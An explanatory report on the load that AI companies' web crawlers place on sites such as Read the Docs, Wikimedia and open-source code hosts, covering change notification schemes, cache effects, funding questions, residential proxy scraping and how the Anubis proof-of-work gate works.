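Read the Docs was already sending the date and the ETag, so the crawler's operator only needed to store them and send them back. The table compares 300 visits to a file or page that never changes, assuming a "not modified" reply takes 500 bytes.

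| 300 visits, no changes | Ordinary requests | Conditional requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to answer | 300 | 300 |
| Data sent for the 5.9 MB file | 1.77 GB | 6 MB |
| Data sent for a 100 KB page | 30 MB | 0.25 MB |
| Processor time, if the page takes 0.2 seconds to build | 60 seconds | up to 60 seconds |

If the crawler fetched every file 300 times, conditional requests would have reduced the 73 TB to about 250 GB and the bill from $5,000 to about $17, even with the bug. They would also have reduced the 1.5 TB of photographs that OpenAI's crawler downloaded from the motorhome forum to little more than 2 GB, provided that the forum's software handled them correctly.

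Sites that build their pages on request save much less. Many servers calculate a page's fingerprint from the finished page, so they have to query the database and build the page before they can check whether it has changed. If it hasn't, the server discards the page and sends the short reply. An owner can avoid this by recording separately when each page last changed, but that takes extra programming. On a forum, a line such as "12 guests online" can also change the fingerprint at every visit, even when nobody has posted. Conditional requests would therefore have done little for EN World, where bots were using up database connections.

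### More than half of crawls find nothing new

Conditional requests reduce the data sent when a page hasn't changed, but the crawler still has to visit to find out whether it has. Cloudflare's *Making AI search smarter* (Conroy, July 2026) estimates that more than half of crawling by well-behaved bots goes to unchanged pages. The share has barely changed since 2021, when Cloudflare's *Crawler Hints* put it at 53% and most of the bots in question belonged to search engines.

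The estimate concerns visits to unchanged pages, so it doesn't show that half of the cost is avoidable. A visit that ends in a "not modified" reply uses far less data than one that ends in a 5.9 MB download. Not every such visit is due to carelessness, either. If a page changes every two weeks and a crawler checks it weekly, the crawler will find nothing new half of the time. Checking less often would reduce the waste but leave the crawler with an out-of-date copy for longer.

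A crawler can avoid this trade-off only if someone else reports the changes. Site owners have long been able to publish a sitemap, a file that lists a site's pages and when each last changed, but keeping one accurate is difficult, especially on a site that combines several kinds of software. In 2021, Cloudflare proposed to track changes for its customers without adding work for their origin servers. It already handles their pages, so it can detect a change by comparing fingerprints or dates. It can also record when each search engine last visited and give that engine a list of the pages that have changed since.

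Cloudflare launched the service, Crawler Hints, in October 2021. It sends the notices through IndexNow, a standard that Microsoft and the search companies Yandex and Seznam.cz developed for announcing new and changed pages. Krivit, who works at Cloudflare, reports in *Crawler Hints supports Microsoft's IndexNow in helping users find new content* that the service had sent about 600 billion notices by August 2022, and comments, "That's a lot of saved crawls." But the number of notices doesn't measure saved crawls, because a search engine can receive a notice and keep crawling on its old schedule. Microsoft's own figure at the time was for page discovery. It had used IndexNow to find about 7% of the new pages that people clicked in its search results.

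### Freshness signals for ChatGPT

In July 2026, Cloudflare started a research programme to give AI search companies similar information, which it calls freshness signals. The programme combines what customers choose to share about changes to their pages with Cloudflare's own data on human and bot traffic. Conroy says Cloudflare will measure how much the signals improve search results and reduce unnecessary crawling, and intends to publish what it learns. The programme covers only search. Cloudflare doesn't share page content through it or allow companies to use the signals to train models.

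A week later, Cloudflare announced a pilot with OpenAI. According to the press release (2026), the pilot focuses on the accuracy and timeliness of answers. ChatGPT can give a wrong answer if its index holds an old version of a page. The Next Web's *Cloudflare spent a year blocking AI crawlers* adds that OpenAI wanted to discover new content sooner.

On 15 October, Cloudflare's *Cloudflare and OpenAI: making AI discovery better for everyone* (2026) presented the work as a way to keep up with changes and make "fewer wasted requests". Five days later, Southern's *ChatGPT Search Can Draw On More Pages After A Cloudflare Pilot* (2026) reported an increase in coverage as the result. Cloudflare said its signals had helped OpenAI index hundreds of millions of new pages.

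That figure doesn't measure a reduction in crawling. OpenAI has to fetch each new page at least once before indexing it, so the pilot may have added hundreds of millions of requests. Whether the total rose or fell depends on how many repeat visits OpenAI skipped. Site owners who want readers may welcome the extra crawling, but it doesn't reduce their costs.

Even if the signals work perfectly, a programme limited to search can remove only a small part of all crawling. Weiss and colleagues attribute 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 to training and more than 36% to mixed-purpose crawlers. That leaves less than 12% for search-only crawlers, agents and everything else. If half of those requests went to unchanged pages and the signals eliminated that half, total crawling would fall by less than 6%. The saving could be larger if operators of mixed-purpose crawlers, such as Google, took part.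 The signals would not affect scrapers that hide behind household connections.

Companies would also still duplicate one another's work. If ten of them each fetched a page only when it changed, the site would send every new version ten times. The EFF, an American digital-rights group, suggests that shared data providers could collect pages once for many AI companies. Cloudflare has proposed AI Index, in which AI developers subscribe to individual sites that have opted in, instead of crawling them indiscriminately. Either system could save far more than one company timing its visits better, but AI companies would have to use the shared providers or subscribe to the sites.

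### Who gains from a skipped crawl

Conditional requests date from the 1990s, long before AI companies began crawling, and Holscher pointed to a ready-made component in Scrapy, a free program for building crawlers, that already supported them. The more likely obstacle is that site owners benefit from them much more than crawler operators do. Read the Docs paid $5,000 to send 73 TB, while the crawler's operator may have paid almost nothing to receive it, since inbound data is often free. The operator saves some storage and computing by skipping a file, but the savings may be too small for anyone to fix the crawler before a site owner complains.

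Change notices also require both websites and search engines to act. Krivit points out that announcing changes is useless if search engines don't use the announcements. A search engine has little reason to rebuild its crawling system for the few sites that send them. Cloudflare can reduce this problem by turning on the notices for many sites at once. Search engines may also find Cloudflare easier to trust than the sites themselves, some of which would report false changes to attract crawlers.

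The early supporters of Crawler Hints included Yandex, DuckDuckGo and the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves copies of web pages. Mark Graham, who directs the Archive's Wayback Machine, expected the hints to help it use its limited servers and bandwidth on more of the pages that had changed. All three organizations have far less money for crawling than Google, and a company that can afford to check everything often has less need of the notices. In 2022, Krivit was still hoping that Google would adopt IndexNow or something similar.

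In 2021 Cloudflare promoted the idea mainly as a way to cut carbon emissions. Five years later it was offering AI companies better answers, which they had a commercial reason to want. Cloudflare's chief executive says OpenAI now pays for hints about when pages change (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*). This gives OpenAI a reason to use the hints, but it is paying for fresher information. Its crawler might therefore visit a news site with hourly updates more often. An archive of old manuals would benefit most from a notice that nothing had changed, but that notice wouldn't improve ChatGPT's answers and would save OpenAI only the small cost of another visit.

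Holscher had offered AI companies much the same service in 2024. Read the Docs was willing to build a system that would alert them when a manual changed, so they could download only the new version. When he wrote his post, the only AI companies that had been in touch were those replying to his reports of abuse.

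## Wikimedia: a donor-funded site under heavy crawling

The Wikimedia Foundation, the American non-profit that runs Wikipedia, received $187.6 million of its $205.4 million income from gifts and grants in the year to June 2025. Its sites carry no advertising. Many crawlers visit them at once and some hide who sent them, so the Foundation has no single company to bill. Read the Docs, by contrast, traced its largest bill to one faulty crawler, and the company behind it paid. The Foundation publishes its accounts and many of its engineers' discussions, so outsiders can compare what it spends on bandwidth with what it spends on people.

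### Half as much media traffic again

*How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, by Foundation staff Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used for downloading images, video and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. It attributed the growth largely to programs that copy Wikimedia Commons, the Foundation's library of 144 million openly licensed files, to supply AI models with images. If such programs caused all of the growth, they were using at least a third of media bandwidth by then.

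The Wikimedia Foundation built its network to handle sudden surges in traffic. Wikipedia handled more than 30 million hits when the basketball player Kobe Bryant died in 2020. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, the English Wikipedia article about him had 2.8 million views in a day, which was also manageable. But many visitors also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. For about an hour, a few of the Foundation's internet connections were full, and pages loaded slowly for some readers until engineers rerouted the traffic.

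People caused that surge, but crawlers were already using some of the spare capacity that should have absorbed it. If a connection is normally 40% full, a surge that uses another 40% of its capacity leaves 20% free. If crawlers have raised the normal load by half, to 60%, the same surge fills the connection.

### Why a bot's page view costs more

Bots account for about 35% of page views on Wikimedia's sites, but at least 65% of what Mueller and colleagues call the most expensive traffic. This traffic consists of requests that the Foundation's caches can't serve, so they go to its core data centres.

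The engineers discovered the bots while moving some of their systems, when they noticed that only a fraction of the requests reaching the core data centres came from clients that ran JavaScript, as web browsers do. Gray's count at PatronView relied on the same difference. This test counts a bot that drives a real browser as a person, which may be why the engineers wrote "at least". It also counts people who have turned JavaScript off as bots. The test doesn't distinguish AI companies' crawlers from search engines' crawlers or researchers' scripts, so the 65% covers automated clients of all kinds.

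Together, the two percentages show how much more often a bot's visit is expensive. Take 1,000 page views, 350 by bots and 650 by people, and suppose that 100 of them reach a core data centre. Bots cause 65 of those and people 35:

> bots: 65 ÷ 350 = 18.6%
> people: 35 ÷ 650 = 5.4%
> ratio: 18.6 ÷ 5.4 ≈ 3.4

A bot's page view is therefore about 3.4 times as likely as a person's to cause an expensive request, regardless of how many of the 1,000 reach the core. This ratio is approximate because the two percentages measure different things. Petrillo and Müller say in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, a 2025 presentation for an internet standards meeting, that the 65% covers bots using every access point. A program that takes data through an interface meant for software can add to the expensive traffic without adding a page view, so the ratio for page views alone may be lower.

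The difference arises because readers, as on other sites, mostly visit a few popular pages, while crawlers request many rarely read ones. The Foundation has two core data centres, both in the United States, and five regional centres that hold cached copies. *Fifty Shades of Caching and How LLMs Paint It Blαck* (Mouzeli, 2025), a talk by a Wikimedia engineer, describes how the surge in AI traffic undermines this arrangement. When a crawler requests an article that nobody has opened for weeks, the request has to go to a core data centre. The regional centre then stores a copy of the page, which often nobody else requests.

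Petrillo and Müller report that Wikipedia gets about 25 billion page views a month. Bots account for 35% of these, which is nearly 9 billion a month, or more than 3,000 every second.

### What crawlers do to other people's cache hits

If bots' requests are 3.4 times as likely as people's to miss the cache, a cache that gets a quarter of its requests from bots will have about 60% more misses than one serving the same number of requests from people alone. At Wikimedia's bot share of 35%, it will have about 86% more. If bots' requests were five times as likely to miss, misses would double once bots made a quarter of the requests.

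This arithmetic is too optimistic because it assumes that people's own requests find the page in the cache as often as before. A cache has limited space, so every rare page a crawler brings in pushes something else out. Many caches, including Cloudflare's, delete whichever page has gone longest without a request, a rule called "least recently used" (LRU).

Suppose a cache has room for 1,000 pages, and readers want 800 popular ones, each at least once an hour. All 800 stay in the cache. Then a crawler starts requesting 500 rare pages an hour. Readers and the crawler now request 1,300 different pages an hour, 300 more than the cache can hold. An article that readers open every few minutes stays, but one they open once an hour is dropped before the next reader arrives. That reader waits longer, and the core data centre has to send a page that the cache would otherwise have supplied.

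Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *Rethinking Web Cache Design for the AI Era*, using a prototype content delivery network based on Wikimedia's design. They found that even modest amounts of traffic from AI crawlers and agents made the cache significantly less efficient. Wildani and Ahmad, who describe the same research for Cloudflare, add a model of an AI agent that searches repeatedly to improve an answer. In each round, between 70% and 100% of the pages it requested were new, so keeping copies of earlier pages helped very little.

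Wildani and Ahmad also compared the hit rate, the share of requests that a cache can answer, on one of Cloudflare's machines with and without the AI crawlers that Cloudflare could identify. They found that the crawlers clearly lowered the rate, but they call the effect "still relatively limited". This result is less alarming than the prototype result and is consistent with AI crawlers' modest share of Cloudflare's total traffic.

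Zhang and colleagues propose that caches act as filters, so that pages requested only by crawlers don't displace pages requested by people. Two existing replacement rules, S3-FIFO and SIEVE, already work somewhat like this. S3-FIFO puts each new page in a small waiting area and moves it to the main store only if it gets another request. SIEVE marks pages that have had another request since they arrived and deletes unmarked ones first. Pages that a crawler fetches only once therefore don't stay in the cache for long. In Cloudflare's initial experiments, such rules could give human readers the same cache hit rate with or without AI traffic.

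The longer-term proposal is a separate cache for AI traffic. Requests from an agent answering a live question would go to a larger, somewhat slower cache than the one people use. Training crawlers, which can tolerate longer delays, would use slower storage close to the origin server or wait in a queue until the site was less busy.

These changes would protect readers from delays, but better replacement rules would not reduce the work of serving a crawler's first request for a rare page. Wikimedia would still have to fetch the page from the core or keep a copy of it permanently. At a Wikimedia developers' meeting in May 2025, a participant asked why the Foundation didn't cache everything. According to the session notes, *Responsible Use of Infrastructure*, the article source text alone takes up about 500 GB, and finished pages are larger. Editors keep changing the pages, and every old version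 and every variation of an address needs its own copy. The staff thought caching everything would probably cost too much.

### Asking programs to identify themselves

Until 2025, the Foundation's engineers mostly blocked crawlers one at a time as they caused trouble. The Foundation has about 40 site reliability engineers, who keep its servers working, and crawlers constantly interrupted them. The crawlers visited not only the encyclopedia but also the Foundation's bug tracker and code review system.

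The Foundation responded with a programme called Responsible Use of Infrastructure, which became part of its plan for 2025–26. It aims to identify who is using the sites, build better interfaces for programs, explain how to reuse content, and enforce limits. The programme started with data on how programs were collecting the Foundation's content, followed by an action plan and the April 2025 post. According to the meeting notes, more than 200 media outlets picked up the post, and it changed "at least 2 or 3 conversations" with large companies. The Foundation then updated its policy for robots, which had not changed since 2009.

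On 2 March 2026, the Foundation announced limits on how fast programs may use its APIs, the interfaces through which software requests data instead of web pages. Tweed (2026) writes in *New global API rate limits* that about 33% of API requests came from clients that didn't identify themselves. The Foundation planned to set low limits for anonymous requests in early March and higher limits for identified ones in early April. Bots approved by the volunteer community and clients the Foundation knows well are exempt. Tools running on the Foundation's hosting service for volunteers are also exempt for now. Anyone who needs more can apply for approval, ask the Foundation, or use its paid service.

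The Foundation used to advise programs not to log in, because it could answer anonymous requests from the cache more often. With the limits, it now asks them to log in so that it can tell them apart, though this may mean answering fewer requests from the cache. Tweed expects no significant effect at current levels of use, and says the Foundation will work on caching for logged-in requests.

A limit of this kind works well on clients that identify themselves and slow down when told to. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested AI search agents by asking them about pages on servers the researchers controlled. None of the services waited when a server sent a Retry-After header, the standard way to tell a client how long to wait before trying again. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents identified themselves and normally sent one request per question. The agent from xAI, the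 developer of Grok, presented itself as an ordinary browser, sent a median of six requests per question, and used addresses on more than a thousand networks, so a limit on each address would hardly affect it.

The same tests found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reduce load by reusing a page fetched for one user to answer another user's question. This mainly avoids repeat fetches of popular articles, which Wikimedia's caches already serve with little computing work. Reuse helps much less with an obscure article that only one user asks about.

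### Four days in May

Two months after announcing the API limits, the Foundation had a partial outage that showed how hard it is to identify which client to limit. Wikidata is the Foundation's free database of facts. People can query it through the Wikidata Query Service, for example to find which cities have had a female mayor. Caching helps little when every query is different.

The service was disrupted for almost 95 hours, from 7 to 11 May 2026. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), drawing on the Foundation's own review of the incident, reports that half of all outside requests timed out at the peak. Six servers returned data more than 20 hours old. Engineers based their first limits on a sample of one in every 128 requests, which missed a scraper. They found it four days after the disruption began, when someone read the logs by hand. Meanwhile, the limits had restricted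 legitimate users.

Sampling suits popular web pages better than database queries. If a client sends 100 queries, a one-in-128 sample will on average contain fewer than one of them, even if each query occupies the database for a long time. The Foundation hasn't said whether this is why the sample failed.

In October, the Foundation disclosed that agents run by OpenAI had sent its servers millions of automated requests and the query service hundreds of thousands of queries. It said this traffic may have contributed to the May outage, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) also reported. In its review, the Foundation blamed "aggressive web scrapers" without naming OpenAI, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's agents were the scraper that the sample missed. The service was already fragile because it runs on Blazegraph, database software that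 its developers abandoned in 2018. The Foundation plans to replace Blazegraph by mid-2027.

In January, scrapers took the query service down completely. An engineer hastily blocked requests without proper identification, and the block shut out a user whose program made two requests an hour.

According to Datta, in *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan*, the Foundation plans to automate its defences so that reliability engineers spend 50% less time fighting scrapers. It also wants to reserve some media capacity for people, which would help during another surge like the one after Jimmy Carter's death, and to move more commercial bots to its paid service.

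### Hosting is under 2% of spending

Hosting is a small part of the Wikimedia Foundation's spending. Internet hosting cost $3,120,819 in the year to June 2023 (Wikimedia Foundation, 2023) and $3,116,445 the following year, according to the Foundation's next audited accounts. The total spending and pay figures below come from the Foundation's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, and the Enterprise revenue comes from the annual report of Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's paid service.

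| Year to June | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet hosting | $3.1 million | about $3.5 million |
| Pay and benefits | $102.0 million | $108.9 million |
| Total spending | $178.6 million | $189.7 million |
| Hosting as a share of spending | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Enterprise revenue | $3.4 million | $8.3 million |
| Enterprise revenue as a share of spending | 1.9% | 4.4% |

Media traffic started to grow in January 2024, halfway through the first of these years, but the hosting bill didn't rise that year. One likely reason is that large sites often pay for a connection's capacity rather than for each gigabyte, so extra traffic costs nothing until the connection is full. The later rise of roughly $400,000 wasn't all due to crawlers on the public sites, since Enterprise's hosting charges grew by $158,000 in the same year.

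The hosting line may leave out machines that the Foundation buys. The Foundation spreads the cost of such purchases over several years as depreciation, which came to $4.6 million in 2024–25 for all its equipment and software. Even together, hosting and depreciation were only about 4% of spending, while pay and benefits were 57%.

Most of that payroll has nothing to do with crawlers, so the two percentages alone don't show which burden is larger. The Foundation hasn't published how many hours its engineers spend on scrapers. But if each of the 40 reliability engineers costs it $150,000 a year, the team costs $6 million, and the $400,000 rise in hosting equals less than 7% of that, or between three and four weeks of each engineer's year. The team describes "constant disruption" and has made halving the work an official goal, so it very probably spends more time than that on scrapers.

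Wikimedia's position is therefore closer to PatronView's than to that of Read the Docs or the motorhome forum. Crawlers mainly create work for it and make its sites less reliable, so repaying the Foundation by the gigabyte would leave most of the burden uncompensated.

### The customers who pay

The Foundation announced Wikimedia Enterprise in 2021, before the rush for training data, to charge companies that use its content in very large volumes. Customers get the same articles as everyone else, but in a form that software can read easily, with frequent updates and guaranteed availability. heise's *Wikipedia becomes fee-based for AI bots* reports that light use is free and that prices for heavy use are negotiated. These prices depend on how quickly a customer wants updates and how much support it needs. The Foundation charges no royalties for the content itself.

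In June 2025 the service had 13 commercial customers, including organisations that were trying it out or paying in kind. New customers that year included the AI companies Pleias, Nomic AI and ProRata.ai, and the search engine Ecosia. The Foundation has since made agreements with Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, but the accounts to June 2025 may not reflect them.

Enterprise's revenue of $8.3 million was more than twice the Foundation's entire hosting bill. The service cost $4.4 million to run, leaving a profit of $3.9 million, enough to cover the hosting bill. But over its first three and a half years, its total profit was only $646,000, because it lost money in the early years.

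Enterprise customers pay for convenience and reliability rather than a licence, since anyone can use the content free of charge under its open licence. They paid nearly twice what the service cost, so the price does more than repay serving costs. A company that doesn't need the convenience or reliability can go on scraping, and Mueller found companies scraping even material that Enterprise offers. Petrillo and Müller observed that large companies don't always know what their own crawlers do, and that several teams in one company may take the same data.

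### Do donors subsidise AI companies?

Khattar and Kostakis (2026) argue in *Mining the commons* that Wikipedia's donors, who thought they were supporting an encyclopedia, ended up "unwittingly subsidising proprietary AI training". Small donations from readers used to pay for the servers. Then scrapers became the heaviest users, while the companies behind them avoided the costs and drew readers away from the site. Khattar and Kostakis consider this lawful but unethical, because volunteers wrote the articles for a shared resource and get nothing back from the models.

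The accounts give a rough upper limit on the hosting part of this subsidy. About 18 cents of a $10 donation in 2024–25 went on hosting. If bots caused 65% of that expense, their share was about 12 cents, and only some of those bots belonged to AI companies. Enterprise's profit was larger than the bots' total share of hosting costs, so commercial customers as a group more than covered that share, although the companies that paid weren't necessarily the ones that scraped.

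Losing readers could hurt the Wikimedia Foundation more than hosting costs do. Many of Wikipedia's donors first come as readers, and fewer people may visit when an AI product answers their question. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports a University of Washington estimate that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, cut search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5%. Google disputes the measure. If every donor arrived through search and donations fell in proportion, the Foundation would lose more than $9 million a year, nearly three times its hosting bill. The real loss must be smaller, since many donors come another way. The accounts show no fall so far, with contributions up 7.5% in 2024–25.

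Khattar and Kostakis propose a commons levy, which would treat large-scale AI use as a privileged commercial activity and charge for it. They argue that AI companies are making Wikipedia an essential part of a profitable product rather than only reading it in bulk. The money could support smaller language editions, contributors and community governance. They don't set a rate or say who would collect the levy. Their argument draws on server costs, but the charge would reflect what companies do with the content, so it is closer to a payment for the content's value than a repayment of serving costs.

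Khattar and Kostakis also worry about the Foundation's paid agreements. If a few AI companies provide much of its income, they could influence what it does by threatening to leave. Secret terms and a lack of community oversight would make this worse. Khattar and Kostakis therefore want the Foundation to limit the share of its budget that comes from any one company or sector, and to look for more public and philanthropic money.

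They are wrong to say that the Foundation began to pursue licensing deals only after scraping had caused a bandwidth crisis, because Enterprise was already earning $3.4 million in 2023–24. The dependence they fear is still distant, as Enterprise provides 4% of the Foundation's revenue. In May 2025 the Foundation formally capped the service at 30% of revenue. With other income unchanged, Enterprise could grow to about $84 million, ten times its 2024–25 level, before reaching the cap. The cap applies to the service as a whole, so it wouldn't stop a single customer from providing nearly all of that money.

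### The right to copy everything

The main reply to the subsidy argument is that Wikipedia's contributors chose a free licence. It lets anyone copy and adapt their work, including for profit, if they credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms. The Foundation's mission is to spread educational content around the world, and an AI product partly serves that mission when it gives accurate information from Wikipedia to someone who would never have opened the site. Petrillo and Müller write that putting Wikipedia behind a wall "is opposed to our mission". But they want AI products to name Wikipedia as the source, partly because people who don't know where an answer came from are unlikely to become editors or donors.

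This is a good reply to the claim that crawler operators should pay for the articles, but a weaker reply to the claim that they should pay for the serving costs. A licence to copy an article doesn't oblige the Foundation to deliver it millions of times at its own expense. Mueller and colleagues make the same distinction: "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not."

Copying content is harder to separate from using the site's servers when the only practical way to copy something is to download it from the live site. The Wikimedia Foundation has long offered dumps, which are complete downloadable copies, of its text. But it has offered none of the media files on Commons for over a decade, as HaeB, an editor at Wikipedia's community newspaper, pointed out in a comment under Mueller and colleagues' article. The images that AI companies want most are therefore not available as dumps. HaeB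 also cited the "right to fork", a guiding principle under which the Foundation promises to support people who make complete copies of its projects, whatever their purpose, so that the community can start again elsewhere if the Foundation fails it.

Mueller answered that a media dump might help researchers and volunteers but would probably not stop commercial scraping. Companies prefer one tool that works on every website, and they scrape Wikipedia's text even though dumps of it exist. Her colleagues at the May meeting agreed and mentioned technical and possibly legal obstacles to creating one for media.

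The new robot policy limited media downloads to 25 megabits per second, and HaeB suggested working out what that meant for anyone who wanted to copy Commons. Wikimedia Finland, a volunteer organisation, had once downloaded the whole collection, about a million gigabytes, in three months. At 25 megabits per second, it would take ten years, so anyone who wants a full copy sooner needs the Foundation's permission. Mueller said that the Foundation would allow exceptions or refer heavy users to Enterprise, and a colleague said it had no intention of blocking all image downloads. Sending that much data would cost around $10,000 at DigitalOcean's or Vultr's price of a cent per gigabyte. The Foundation could afford that for a single copy, but the total would grow quickly if it sent a new copy to every AI company.

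## Open-source code hosts: defences that readers pay for

Wikimedia's media library is hard to copy in bulk, but anyone can copy an open-source project with one command. Most projects keep their code in Git, a program that records every change to a set of files. Its "clone" command downloads the current files with their whole history. A company can get all the code of Linux, the free operating system, this way. Many crawlers read the code host's web pages instead, which makes the host's servers do far more work.

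### A page for every change

A commit is a change recorded in Git. A code host usually gives every commit its own page, showing which lines changed. It may also offer the commit as a downloadable patch, a history of each file, a "blame" page that names the last person to change each line, and a comparison of any two versions. Storing all these pages in advance would be impractical, so the host runs Git to build each one when somebody requests it.

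*Creepy crawlies* (Ryabitsev, 2026) describes the result at kernel.org, where Linux developers keep their code and Ryabitsev helps run the servers. The main Linux repository has about 1.48 million commits, and the site also holds 922 forks (developers' own copies). Forks need little extra disk space because they share most of their data, but each has its own web addresses. That makes about 1.4 billion commit pages, nearly all duplicates. Pages comparing two commits are even more numerous, since 1.48 million commits make about 1.1 trillion pairs.

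In August 2026 the site was receiving about 6 million requests a day for seemingly random commits. Of its 90 processor cores, 14 to 16 only built commit pages for scrapers, more than all legitimate use required, including cloning. About 2 million requests a day got past the site's defences, so each page took roughly two-thirds of a second of processor time. At that rate, a crawler would need almost two years to read every commit page once.

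The load is also uneven. Earlier that month, Ryabitsev reported 40,000 requests a minute, which would come to 58 million a day if it continued, and estimated that scrapers used about 30% of the site's capacity. The site still usually responds quickly. When it goes down, the cause is more often a badly designed automated testing system making many partial clones at once than scrapers, so cloning can also strain the host's servers.

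Ryabitsev thinks scraper operators value the kernel's history because so much of it predates AI-written code. But the scrapers imitate ordinary browsers, and one participant in the discussion of his posts called AI training only "a best guess" about their purpose.

### SourceHut, Fedora and Diaspora

SourceHut is a small code host that charges developers a subscription but lets anyone read public projects for free. In *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, its founder, Drew DeVault, wrote on 17 March 2025 that he had spent between 20% and 100% of his time each week for several months fighting AI crawlers (DeVault, 2025). In a 40-hour week, that is 8 to 40 hours, or $240 to $1,200 at $30 an hour. He also reported dozens of brief outages a week, even though he was adjusting the defences several times a day, and delays of weeks or months to important work.

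The crawlers ignored robots.txt and requested blame pages, every page of every history and every commit. DeVault considers it victim-blaming to advise hosts to cache more, write faster software or pay Cloudflare. More caching would help SourceHut no more than it would help Wikimedia serve its rarely read pages.

DeVault also wrote in *You cannot have our user's data* (April 2025) that SourceHut would refuse to share its data with AI companies in bulk even if they offered to pay. He argued that the data belongs to its users, so SourceHut has no right to sell it. In August 2026, crawlers were still causing outages, and SourceHut (2026) also blamed AI for the soaring cost of hardware. It announced a ban on AI-assisted work in new projects from 10 September, mostly for ethical and political reasons rather than because of crawling.

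Fedora, a free version of Linux sponsored by the software company Red Hat, runs a code host called Pagure. Slashdot reported in March 2025 that Kevin Fenzi, one of Fedora's system administrators, had blocked all traffic from Brazil to Pagure after other measures failed. In December, Fenzi wrote in *Scrapers and ideas for how to deal with them* (2025) that Anubis, a program that makes visitors' devices solve a small computation, had stopped most scrapers running from known cloud services, but others continued to arrive from hundreds of thousands of addresses.

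Fedora was short of processing power, not bandwidth. The scrapers requested pages that needed a database or a Git repository, and sometimes compressed archives of whole versions. Fenzi moved Pagure to a much larger server and added processors to another service. Michael Winters, a participant in the discussion, warned that the fight was exhausting the administrators and halting other infrastructure work. Scrapers were still a problem in June 2026, when the Flock to Fedora conference included a talk about them, *scrapers gotta scrape scrape scrape* (2026).

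The Diaspora project, which develops software for a decentralised social network, had much more success against crawlers. In December 2024 Dennis Schubert, who runs some of the project's websites, reported that 70% of their traffic came from AI companies' crawlers. According to figures quoted by nixCraft, OpenAI's crawlers made up a quarter of all traffic, Amazon's 15% and Anthropic's 4.3%, based on how the crawlers identified themselves. In a forum comment under the name denschub, Schubert said he had closed the project wiki's page histories to anyone who hadn't logged in. His post spread widely, and then nearly all the crawling stopped, though nobody knows why.

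### Requests from household connections

A few months later, another of Schubert's sites received requests that did not include any company's name. In *Dynamic Denial of Crawlers*, Schubert (2025) counted 2.7 million requests in 206 hours of heavy activity between late June and 10 July, from 1.3 million IP addresses, or about two requests per address. More than half of the addresses were in Brazil and a fifth in Vietnam. The visitors claimed to use outdated browsers and never downloaded images or style files, so they were almost certainly programs.

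Most of the addresses seemed to belong to home and mobile connections. Some companies sell access to such connections through residential proxy networks. They pay app makers to include code in free programs, such as browser extensions or television apps. Once someone installs one of these programs, the code can pass other people's web requests through that person's connection, so the requests appear to come from an ordinary home.

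Several hosts independently suspected this arrangement. In *Wiki under heavy load by new wave of scrapers*, Jonglez (2025) thought that people, mostly in Brazil, were being paid to relay the requests that overloaded the wiki of OpenWrt, a free operating system for routers. In its message *scraperbot protection*, Sourceware, which hosts programming tools, suspected "free" VPN services, which route a user's traffic through another connection. A security researcher told Schubert that the traffic he received very probably came from a crawling network, most likely one collecting data for AI models. None of these hosts traced the requests to a particular AI company.

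Blocking by address depends on recognising a scraper from its past requests. At kernel.org, a scraper's address typically makes three to five requests and doesn't return. Ryabitsev can sometimes identify it afterwards from the old, obscure commits it requested, but by then a ban is useless. A limit on requests per address would fail too, as at PatronView. If each address made four or five requests, all 6 million daily requests would come from 1.2 to 1.5 million addresses.

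A ban can also affect people who have nothing to do with the scraping. Internet providers often put many customers behind one public address, so one infected or rented connection can get all of them blocked. One participant in Fenzi's discussion said Fedora frequently blocked one of his providers.

Households whose connections carry the requests are also affected. They may use up a mobile data allowance, find their connection slower, or have to pass tests or be refused access on unrelated sites. Some may have accepted money or a free program in return for the use of their connection, but may not have understood what they were agreeing to.

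### How Anubis works

Iaso announced Anubis in January 2025, in *Block AI scrapers with Anubis*, after AI scrapers had been overwhelming Iaso's own Git server. It was soon protecting sites far beyond the programming world. 404 Media's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers* reported nearly 200,000 downloads and listed UNESCO, the GNOME desktop project and the video software project FFmpeg among the users.

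Anubis is a proof-of-work gate. It stands between visitors and the website, and a typical visit goes like this:

1. A browser requests a page. If Anubis considers the request suspicious and the browser has no valid pass, Anubis sends a short page with a challenge, which is a string of characters, and a script.
2. The script adds a number to the challenge and puts the result through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into a fixed-length code, or hash. Changing the number changes the hash unpredictably.
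3. If the hash starts with enough zeros, the script has found an answer. Otherwise it tries another number.
4. The browser returns the successful number. Anubis checks it by calculating a single hash, then gives the browser a cookie that serves as a pass.
5. The browser sends the cookie with later requests, and Anubis lets them through until it expires. Ormandy (2025), in *Anubis*, found that the default was seven days.

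The number of required zeros is called the difficulty. SHA-256 hashes are usually written in hexadecimal, which has 16 digits, so the chance that any one digit is zero is 1 in 16. For *d* leading zeros, the chance is 1 in 16^*d*:

> average number of attempts = 16^*d*
> difficulty 4: 16 × 16 × 16 × 16 = 65,536
> difficulty 5: 65,536 × 16 = 1,048,576

These are averages, and about one visitor in seven needs more than twice as many attempts. Each extra zero multiplies the visitor's work by 16, while the site still checks only one hash.

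The default difficulty was 4 when Ormandy, a security researcher, examined the program in August 2025. Zakaria (2026), in *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, still gave 4 as the common default in July 2026, although kernel.org has raised its setting to 5. Zakaria assumes that a program written to run directly on a computer can make 50 million attempts a second, and a script in a browser half a million. The table also includes a slow phone that makes 100,000 attempts a second, and difficulty 6 for comparison.

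| Average computing time | Difficulty 4 | Difficulty 5 | Difficulty 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast computer, dedicated program | 1.3 milliseconds | 21 milliseconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Browser at Zakaria's rate | 0.13 seconds | 2 seconds | 34 seconds |
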